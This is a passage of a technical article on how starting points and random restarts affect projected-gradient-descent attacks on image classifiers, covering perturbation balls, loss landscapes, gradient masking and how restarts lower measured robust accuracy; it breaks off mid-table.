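# Random Restarts and Starting Points in the Search for Adversarial Examples

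## Why an attack's starting point matters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classification, where a neural network that labels a photograph of a cat correctly may call it a dog after a change too small for a person to notice. An attack searches for such a change, and where the search starts can determine whether it succeeds.

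Researchers fix a distance ε in advance, and the attacker may use any image within that distance of the original. The set of these images is the *perturbation ball*. For images the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, publicly ranks defended image classifiers and sets ε = 8/255 for this dataset. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 8. Under the ℓ∞ norm the ball is a box, and because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check one by one.

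Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the setting is highly limited, but argue that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also distinguish attackers by what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. An attacker with *output-only* access (the literature says "black-box") can submit images and see either a score for each class or just the winning label. Evaluators mostly test with white-box attacks because a model that withstands all of them also withstands output-only attacks, but not necessarily the reverse.

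### What the attacker maximizes

A classifier gives each class a raw score, its *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class. The attacker wants some wrong class to have a logit above $z_y$. As a guide for a search, though, the bare question "right or wrong?" is nearly useless, because the answer stays the same under almost every small change and so has no slope to follow. Attackers substitute a loss, a number that varies smoothly with the image and tends to rise as the model gets closer to an error. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two most common ones:

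$$L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so the model is wrong when this loss is positive. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold that separates right predictions from wrong ones. For example, if a model with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.3, it is right when the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, but wrong when one of them gets 0.4. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses work about equally well against most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases.

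With a loss $L$ in hand, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that keep the image inside the ball. This is the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also turned it around for defence. In their *adversarial training*, the model learns from images that an attack has already altered.

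### Why there are many local maxima

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the ball of permitted inputs. A white-box attacker follows the gradient uphill and stops making progress at a local maximum, a point from which no small permitted move leads higher. The starting point would hardly matter if the landscape had a single hill, but the loss of a deep network has many, so the starting point can determine which one the attacker climbs.

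One reason the starting point matters is that a model can be wrong in several ways. The change that makes a cat look more like a dog to the model is different from the change that makes it look more like a truck, and the margin loss depends only on whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the current point. Gowal and colleagues use a toy example to show that this alone can trap a search, even when the model is linear. The input is a single number, and class 0 of three classes is correct. Moving right raises the logit of class 1, but never enough to overtake class 0 within the permitted interval. Moving left raises the logit of class 2, which does overtake class 0. The margin loss is therefore V-shaped, and only its left end is an error. A search that starts in the left half succeeds, while one that starts in the right half climbs to the right end and fails. One random start succeeds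 50% of the time, and at least one of two independent starts succeeds $1 - (1 - 0.5)^2 = 75\%$ of the time. In a second version of the example, the slope that leads to the error covers much less of the interval, and two starts succeed only 25% of the time, or about 13% for each start.

In the same paper's next experiment, the search got two tries on each of a million random linear classifiers with three classes. It succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could in principle get misclassified, but on only 92.39% of those where just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. The effect is modest in this simple setting, but it is a problem for evaluators because better classifiers leave fewer wrong classes within reach, which makes the search depend more on starting on the right side.

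The other reason is that deep networks are far from linear. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple function with a kink in it, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. As the image changes, individual units switch on and off, and each switch changes the slope of the loss. Thousands of units divide the ball into a vast number of small regions, each with its own slope, and the loss surface can form bumps and dead ends where these regions meet. The direction that looks steepest at the starting point may therefore lead to one of the lower peaks. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) makes this point about projected gradient descent, the most widely used attack.

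### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a single move. From the current image $x^t$ it computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each step moves uphill on $L$, despite the word "descent". The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number per colour value, and the attack keeps only the sign of each, so every value moves by the same amount α, up or down. This suits the ℓ∞ ball, which lets each value change by up to 8 independently of the others. If no value may move by more than α in one step, then moving every value by exactly α in its uphill direction gives the largest increase in $L$ predicted from the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it.

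If a colour value is 100 in the original image and the attack may change it by up to 8, the permitted range is 92 to 108. With a step size α of 2, which Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a current value of 107 with a positive gradient moves to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. A second pixel with the same original value, currently at 95 with a negative gradient, moves to 93, which is within the range, so the projection doesn't change it. For a third pixel with an original value of 3, the permitted range would be −5 to 11. Pixel values can't be negative, so implementations also clip the result to the valid range. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) does this after every step. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats.

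A *run* is one complete search of this kind from one starting point. Durgule notes that nothing in PGD is random once the starting point is fixed, so the same start on the same deterministic model always leads to the same final image. Getting a different result without changing the settings requires a new starting point. A *restart* is a further run on the same input from a new starting point, and the input counts as fooled if any of the runs succeeds. By the usual convention, "R restarts" means R runs in all. Durgule, for example, attacks small images of clothing with 20 steps and three restarts and keeps the worst outcome for each image. Random restarts are older than adversarial examples. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) traces them to general optimization, where methods such as hill-climbing have long used them to escape poor local optima.

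The starting point also limits where a short run can go. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against runs of seven steps. Seven steps of size 2 move a colour value by at most 14, and the permitted range is 16 wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. The 20-step runs in their hardest test can cross the whole range, but they may still move toward a poor local maximum of the loss.

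The importance of the starting point is less clear in practice than the toy example suggests, and the best-known evidence seems at first to show that it matters little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at distinct maxima, about as far from one another as random points in the ball. Yet for any one image the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD.

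Even when different runs reach maxima with similar loss, the starting point matters if an image's final points fall on both sides of the model's decision boundary. Small differences in loss then decide whether the model labels the image correctly, so the attack's success depends on where it happens to start. If all the final points lie well past the boundary, or all well short of it, one run is as informative as a thousand. The study's ten images are too few to show how common the mixed cases are, and the study does not rule out isolated, much higher maxima that its runs never found.

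### Why a weak search flatters the model

Evaluators summarize an attack by the model's *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after the attack. They want to know the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, because it produces an image that the model gets wrong, but a failed attack may have missed such an image. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case figure, and weaknesses in the search push it higher.

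Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the measured accuracy of a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network depends on the attack. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of full size ε, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Gowal and colleagues later attacked the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. Its listed accuracy was 45.21% under 20 steps and 10 restarts, and they reduced it to 44.03%.

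*Certified* methods instead give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. They prove, for a given input, that no point in the ball changes the label, and certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and the proof succeeded for 35.84% of inputs. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which are less than one point apart, so a better search would hardly change the estimate for this network.

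Such a narrow gap requires a network built for the purpose, and that design lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which this network classifies correctly only 53.69% of the time. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher did better under attack, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the teacher's estimated certified accuracy is roughly zero. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison is 40.39%. By contrast, robust accuracy under attack had already risen from 44% to 71% on the RobustBench ranking by 2023, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. For the strongest models, then, nearly all the evidence of robustness comes from attacks that failed, so it matters how thorough those attacks were.

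### When the gradient itself misleads

A search can also fail because of *gradient masking*, which has little to do with where the search starts. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of it. The gradients of these defences were missing or wrong, random, or became vanishingly small or extremely large over a very long computation. With attacks adapted to each case, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The clearest symptom of masking they list is an output-only attack that beats a white-box one, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything an output-only attacker can.

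Masking can arise unintentionally. On Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, PGD could hardly find adversarial examples when distance was measured differently, in ℓ2, even when the bound allowed changes large enough to alter the digit for a human reader. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the first layer had learned to round pixels to black or white, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow.

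A more recent case combines gradient masking with a badly shaped loss landscape. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested a defence that adds random noise to several rescaled copies of the image and then combines predictions from many layers of the network. A plot of its loss showed spikes and local optima everywhere. AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and a plain PGD attack with 500 steps left it with 54.0%. They then removed the combining rule that masked the gradients, averaged each gradient over many draws of the noise, and adjusted the loss and the number of steps, which reduced accuracy to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, but a drop of fifty points is too large to be sampling error. Fresh starting points alone would probably have done little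 here, because the gradient would be just as uninformative at each of them.

The first version of that study erred in the opposite direction and made the defence look weaker than it was. It ran the attack in several stages and measured the permitted change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the final images lay well outside the ball. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value only if the projection keeps every image inside the ball around the original.

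For a given model and ball, someone running PGD mainly chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. The starting point determines which local maximum of the loss the attack climbs toward, while the other three affect how it climbs. The starting point is also the one choice that an evaluator can vary repeatedly, with a predictable amount of compute, without redesigning the attack. The discussion below covers starting points and restarts, beginning with the simplest policy, a start drawn at random from the ball.

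## Uniform random starts and what repeating them adds

The simplest way to choose a starting point is to pick one uniformly at random from the perturbation ball, which is called a *uniform start*. The attacker runs PGD from that point and, if the run fails, picks another. Mądry and colleagues started their runs this way in 2017, and Durgule still did in 2026. Picking a point takes almost no computation. Because the choice doesn't depend on the model or on earlier runs, every new run on an image has the same chance of success, which makes the value of repetition easy to calculate.

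### Drawing the point

Under the ℓ∞ norm the limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker adds an independent random number to each one, with every number between −ε and ε equally likely. The other two common norms limit the change as a whole. The ℓ2 size of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. For both of these the attacker first draws one number $u_i$ per colour value from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and then brings the result to the right size:

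$$\ell_\infty:\; \delta_i \sim U(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon) \qquad\quad \ell_2:\; \delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert_2} \qquad\quad \ell_1:\; \delta = \Pi_1(u, \varepsilon)$$

Here $\Pi_1$ is the projection onto the ℓ1 ball of radius ε. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the rules for the PGD attacks in AutoAttack. The Gaussian draw is useful because the resulting change is equally likely to point in any direction. The ℓ2 rule puts every start on the surface of the ball, but this makes almost no difference for images, because in 3,072 dimensions about 95% of the ball's volume lies within the outermost 0.1% of its radius.

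Unlike simple rescaling, the ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. The amount is set so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. At ε = 12, a common ℓ1 limit for CIFAR-10, it is about 2.5, and only about 37 of the 3,072 Gaussian numbers stay nonzero. An ℓ1 start therefore alters only about one colour value in eighty.

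Any of these draws can produce invalid pixel values. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, clips each start to between 0 and 1, the range its code uses for images. Clipping keeps the start inside the ball, because the original image is valid and clipping only moves a colour value back toward it. But it makes the draw slightly uneven. For a dark pixel with a value of 3 on the 0–255 scale and a limit of 8, five in sixteen ℓ∞ draws fall below zero and are clipped to 0.

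Under ℓ1 the order of operations matters much more. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) point out that the attacker can search only the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies inside the box of valid images, and that projecting onto the ball and then clipping does not give the nearest point in that region. Suppose an image has two values, 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 limit is 0.4, and the random point is at 1.4 and 0.7. Projecting onto the ball gives 1.25 and 0.55, and clipping then gives 1.0 and 0.55, a total change of 0.15. The nearest valid point is 1.0 and 0.7, a total change of 0.3. The two-step method loses half of the change, and it does the same at every later step of the attack. Croce and Hein show that the exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute, and the attacks they tested with it reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost all cases.

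The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), another component of AutoAttack, starts closer to the original image. Instead of looking for the highest loss within a fixed ball, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. As Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe it, the first run starts at the original image itself, and each later run starts at a random point at distance

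$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min\{u, \varepsilon\},$$

where $u$ is now the size of the smallest successful change so far. If FAB has already found an adversarial example 5/255 away, the next run starts 2.5/255 away. This makes sense for a search whose next useful answer has to lie closer than the last one. Torchattacks follows the same rule but makes only one run unless the user asks for more, so by default its version of FAB involves no random start at all.

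### Why a random point barely moves the output

A uniform random start in the ℓ∞ ball shifts nearly every colour value, by half the permitted amount on average, but the model's output hardly changes because the effects of these shifts mostly cancel out.

Suppose that the loss is linear within the ball, so that a change δ alters it by $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient at the original image. A sign step of full size sets each $\delta_i$ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of $g_i$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In a random draw about half of the terms are negative, and the expected change is exactly zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation. A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε has variance ε²/3, and the variances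 of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2 \, \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} = \frac{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

If all $d$ gradient entries have the same size $c$, then $\lVert g \rVert_1 = dc$ and $\lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}\,c$. The sign step then moves the loss $\sqrt{3d}$ times as far as the random draw typically does. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is $\sqrt{3 \times 3{,}072} = 96$.

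Suppose an image has a margin loss of −2, and a full sign step would raise it by 3, to +1, which is an error. A uniform draw moves the same loss by about 0.03, up or down. To fool the model without any gradient steps, the draw would have to change the loss by an amount 64 standard deviations above the mean change.

Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the ratio. Its general form is $\sqrt{3}\,\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$, which is about 77 if the gradient entries follow a normal distribution. If only 100 of the 3,072 entries are nonzero, and those are equal in size, the ratio is about 17, so the random draw still achieves very little.

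The ℓ2 version of the calculation gives a ratio of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Theorists knew of this gap before PGD became the standard attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change, up to a constant that depends on how often the noise may succeed. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an attacker who picks a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and finds the worst change within it. That attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times larger than the smallest one. For CIFAR-10, this factor falls from about 55 when $m = 1$ to about 10 when $m = 30$, so a little optimization helps far more than random sampling alone. The same cancellation affects attackers who see only the model's labels. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label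 Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a symmetric random starting direction has zero expected alignment with the direction that would help.

B&B, one of the attacks in Croce and Hein's ℓ1 study, needs a starting point that the model already misclassifies, and its standard procedure looks for one by adding uniform noise. That search failed and the attack crashed, so Croce and Hein started it from random photographs from another dataset instead. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of maxima that PGD had found. The loss dipped in the middle of each line but stayed considerably higher there than at a random point.

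A uniform start is useful only as a starting point for gradient ascent, and it can change the outcome only if the gradient varies across the ball. If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere in the ball, and every run with enough steps would end in the same corner. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how far real networks are from this case using *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a uniformly random point in the ball. It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

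They tracked this alignment while training a network against a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradient at the original image was no longer a useful guide to the rest of the ball, so an attack that took its only step from there usually failed.

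In a much smaller network, they could trace the same collapse to one filter that had turned into an edge detector and strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The cancellation argument breaks down in such a network because noise that is tiny in the image is no longer tiny after the first layer. The starting point of a run should matter a good deal on a model like this, and much less on one with an alignment of 0.95.

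Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that nearly all of the benefit of a random start in one-step training comes from shortening the change made to the image. Earlier work had credited random starts with giving the network more varied examples to learn from. Lemma 1 of their paper shows that a random start followed by one step produces, on average, a shorter change than a full step from the original image. At the recommended settings, the combination is about as long as a plain step of 7/255. Training with plain steps of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% with plain steps of 8/255.

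### Switching random starts on and off

If a uniform start does so little by itself, an attack that begins at the original image should succeed about as often as one that begins at a random point, at least on models whose loss is close to linear. Melis and colleagues tested this on AutoAttack by switching its random starts on and off. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second runs APGD against particular wrong classes, one after another. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square, which uses only the model's output scores and changes square patches of the image at random.

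The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four defended models. Three are ordinary robust models from the RobustBench ranking (two convolutional networks and a vision transformer), and Melis and colleagues attacked them under both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 limit. They attacked the fourth, a network with masked gradients, only under ℓ∞. They also ran the attacks with and without *expectation over transformation* (EoT), which averages gradients over random variations and is meant for defences that involve randomness.

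For the three ordinary models, this gives 48 pairs of results that differ only in whether the starts were random. The attack success rate, the share of images for which an attack finds an adversarial example, is identical in 33 pairs. In 11 more it differs by 0.1 percentage points, or one image in 1,000. The other four pairs differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points. In all four, APGD ran alone and did slightly worse from the random start than from the original image.

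The model with masked gradients responded more, as the table shows.

| Attacks run on the masked model | Success without EoT: starts off → on | Success with EoT: starts off → on |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 64.3% → 65.6% | 65.3% → 65.7% |
| + targeted APGD | 75.6% → 76.7% | 76.5% → 76.0% |
| + FAB | 75.6% → 76.7% | 76.5% → 76.0% |
| + Square | 86.5% → 86.3% | 86.2% → 86.7% |

Without EoT, random starts fooled 11 to 13 more images for the first three sequences. A gain is what one would expect if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide, but I would not draw much from this one, because neither its size nor its sign is stable. Adding Square turns it into a small loss, and with EoT some differences are gains and others are losses. Melis and colleagues used a single random seed, and turning on EoT alone changed the first figure by a full point. Square adds about ten points, so on this model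 changing the kind of attack had roughly ten times the effect of changing the kind of start.

The ablation changes the kind of starting point but keeps the number of runs fixed. It shows that a given run does no better from a random point than from the original image. It does not measure what more runs from new random points would add. Those extra runs are the main reason for using random starts, since a run from the original image gives the same result every time.

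### The arithmetic of repetition

For a given image, model and attack, let $p$ be the *success probability per run*, the chance that one run from a random start fools the model. Each run draws its start independently, so all of $R$ runs fail with probability

$$(1-p)^R.$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding an adversarial example, the attacker needs enough runs to bring this below 0.05. That takes 5 runs at $p = 0.5$, 29 at $p = 0.1$, 299 at $p = 0.01$, and 2,995 at $p = 0.001$. For small $p$, the number of runs is close to $3/p$.

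The formula holds only if an image counts as fooled whenever any run fools it. Many evaluators also check the intermediate points of each run. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for example, an image counts as robust only if no step of any run produced an error. Averaging the accuracies of separate runs is a mistake because it loses the benefit of restarts, which is to catch images that a single run would miss.

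The starts must also be independent, but an attack library can repeat them across runs. Torchattacks resets its random number generator to a fixed seed whenever an APGD attack begins, and the seed is 0 unless the user changes it. Someone who launches the attack ten times on the same batch of images therefore gets the same starting points each time. To get new ones, they have to request ten restarts within one attack or change the seed before each launch.

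Robust accuracy is an average over images, and each image has its own $p$. With $n$ test images, the expected robust accuracy after $R$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)^R.$$

An invented population of 1,000 images illustrates this. For 450 of them, no start leads to an error, so p = 0. Another 500 are easy to attack, with p = 0.9, while 30 have p = 0.1 and 20 have p = 0.005. The table gives the expected number of images in each group that the model still classifies correctly.

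| Images | p | After 1 run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs | After 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 27.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| **Expected robust accuracy** | | **54.7%** | **47.9%** | **46.2%** | **45.0%** |

The first nine extra runs lower the measured accuracy by nearly 7 points, mostly by catching easy images that the first run missed by chance. The next 90 lower it by 1.7 points and the 900 after that by 1.2. Averaging the accuracies of two runs would still give an expected 54.7%, whereas counting an image as fooled when either run succeeds gives 49.9%.

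An evaluator who stops when the curve looks flat can stop too early. In this population, the attack could still fool twelve more images after 100 runs, but the next run has only about a 6% chance of fooling one of them. With one new success every sixteen or seventeen runs, an evaluator could easily conclude that the curve had leveled off while the measured robust accuracy was still more than a point too high.

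The average success probability in this population is 0.453, so accuracy after one run is 54.7%. If every image had exactly that $p$, accuracy after ten runs would be 0.2% instead of 47.9%. You therefore can't predict how much restarts will add from a single-run result. The gain depends on how the images are spread between easy, hard and impossible, and in particular on how many have a small but nonzero $p$.

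Restarts add nothing when the first run already succeeds on every image. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for another attack library, runs PGD three times on 20 CIFAR-10 images and an undefended network, and each run brings accuracy from 95% to 0%. Restarts also add nothing for images with p = 0. Some of these images may be truly robust, while others may have adversarial examples that PGD cannot reach from any starting point, and no number of restarts can distinguish the two. Even the limit of the curve, 45.0% in the invented population, is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

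An evaluator doesn't know $p$ and sees only successes and failures. With 95% confidence, zero successes in 100 runs rules out only values of $p$ above about 3%, since at p = 0.03 the chance of 100 failures is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In general, R failures rule out only values above about 3/R, so even after 1,000 failures $p$ could be 0.3%. An image with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of surviving 100 runs. Such small values matter because robustness is a claim about the worst point in the ball, so the model is non-robust on an image even if only one start in two hundred leads to an error.

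### Where a low success probability comes from

The one-dimensional example by Gowal and colleagues, with its V-shaped margin loss, shows how an image can have adversarial examples even though a single run has only a small chance $p$ of finding one. The left arm of the V is the lead of class 2 over the correct class 0, and climbing it ends in an error. The right arm is the lead of class 1 over class 0, and climbing it does not reach an error. A run climbs whichever arm it starts on, so $p$ is the share of the interval to the left of the bottom of the V. In the first version $p$ is 0.5, and five runs are enough to find an error with 95% confidence. In the harder version, two runs succeed 25% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.13 and the same confidence takes 21 runs.

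Some made-up numbers show what pushes the bottom of the V to one side. Let the change δ run from −1 to 1, and write the lead of each wrong class over class 0 as

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.2 + 0.1\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.4 - 1.5\,\delta.$$

Class 1's margin over the correct class peaks at −0.1, at the right end of the interval. Class 2's margin reaches +0.1 at the left end, so an adversarial example exists there. At the original image, class 1 is only 0.2 behind the correct class, while class 2 is 1.4 behind. The two lines cross at δ = −0.75, so only a start in the leftmost eighth of the interval leads to the error. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds about 23% of the time, close to the figure in the harder version. A run from the original image follows class 1 and always fails. The success probability is low because class 1 is the closest wrong class at most starting points,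 but it can't overtake the correct class anywhere in the interval.

The odds in this example become much worse with thousands of dimensions. Which arm a run climbs depends on the gap between the logits of classes 1 and 2. Class 1 is ahead by 1.2 at the original image, and a permitted change can shift the gap by at most 1.6. With a single dimension, a random start has a fair chance of shifting the gap by most of that amount. If the same shift of 1.6 is instead spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, the cancellation argument applies again, and the standard deviation of the shift falls to 1.6/96, or about 0.017. A random start would then have to land 72 standard deviations out to reach the side of class 2. In practice $p$ is zero, although an adversarial example exists and a run aimed at class 2 from the outset would find it.

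If a network behaved exactly like this, $p$ would be almost 0 or almost 1 for nearly every image, with values in between only where two wrong classes are nearly tied at the original image. Repeating uniform starts would then add very little. In real networks, however, Mądry and colleagues found that the changes leading to different maxima were nearly at right angles to one another, which could not happen if the loss were linear and every run ended in the same corner. This is probably because many colour values have gradients close to zero, so their final values depend on the start but hardly affect the loss.

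The benefit of more restarts therefore seems to depend on how linear the network is within the ball. Gowal and colleagues found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks they examined behave almost linearly near the test images, while Mądry's MNIST network does not. On the MNIST network, the number of restarts appeared to matter much more than the choice of loss. On the CIFAR-10 networks, adding restarts eventually stopped improving ordinary PGD. They took this as a sign that a random start is unlikely to be a good one for some test images, as in the harder version of their example.

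## How far robust accuracy falls as restarts increase

An image survives $R$ runs with probability $(1-p)^R$, but the values of $p$ in real networks have to be found by experiment. Most of the published measurements date from 2017 to 2019, when few evaluators used restarts routinely. The recorded falls in robust accuracy range from a few hundredths of a point to 34 points and seem to depend most on how the network was trained.

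### A hundred thousand runs on ten images

Mądry and colleagues ran the largest early experiment, with 100,000 runs on each of ten images. It suggested that restarts add little, because the final losses for any one image were nearly the same. They let every run continue until its loss stopped rising, and tested two networks per dataset, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks ended at much lower losses, but the losses were tightly grouped for both kinds of network. Mądry and colleagues compared their conjecture about gradient-based attacks to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing time can break it.

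The evidence is strong for those ten images. If 100,000 runs produce no outlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 runs in 100,000 would produce one. The evidence about other images is much weaker. Even if the five images from each dataset were a random sample, five consistent results would be compatible with up to 45% of the dataset behaving differently.

They also recorded the cross-entropy loss, whereas robust accuracy depends on the predicted label, which the loss does not always determine. With ten classes, a model is certainly wrong if it gives the correct class a probability below 10% (a loss above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$), because some other class must then have a higher probability. It is certainly right if the correct class has more than 50% (a loss below $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$). Between 0.69 and 2.30, the predicted label depends on how the model spreads the remaining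 probability over the wrong classes.

If the losses are tightly grouped within this middle band, the success probability per run can therefore take any value. Suppose all runs on an image end with a loss between 0.95 and 1.05, and in one run out of fifty the strongest wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The histogram would look as concentrated as any of Mądry's, yet $p$ would be 0.02, and an attacker would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of finding the error. A histogram of the margin loss would be more informative, because zero separates right answers from wrong ones.

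### Networks that only looked robust

The ten-image experiment covered ordinary and adversarial training. Other training methods can produce a very different loss landscape. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested three that Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow had proposed earlier that year. *Logit squeezing* penalizes a network for large logits. *Clean logit pairing* penalizes it for giving different logits to two unrelated images, and *adversarial logit pairing* for giving different logits to an image and its adversarially altered version. The first two take little compute because training needs no attack, and both had seemed to give substantial robustness.

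Mosbach and colleagues attacked each network in three stages on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. The first stage was a single run of PGD with the usual settings, 40 steps of size 2.55. The second was a single run with 200 steps of size 50, and the third repeated the second from 10,000 random starts. They used the same three stages on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs, but with a limit of 16, other step settings and 100 runs in the last stage. On Tiny ImageNet, each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

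| Network | Usual settings, 1 run | More and larger steps, 1 run | More and larger steps, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST (10,000 runs)** | | | |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training + adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| **CIFAR-10 (100 runs)** | | | |
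| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| **Tiny ImageNet (100 runs)** | | | |
| Kannan's released adversarial logit pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

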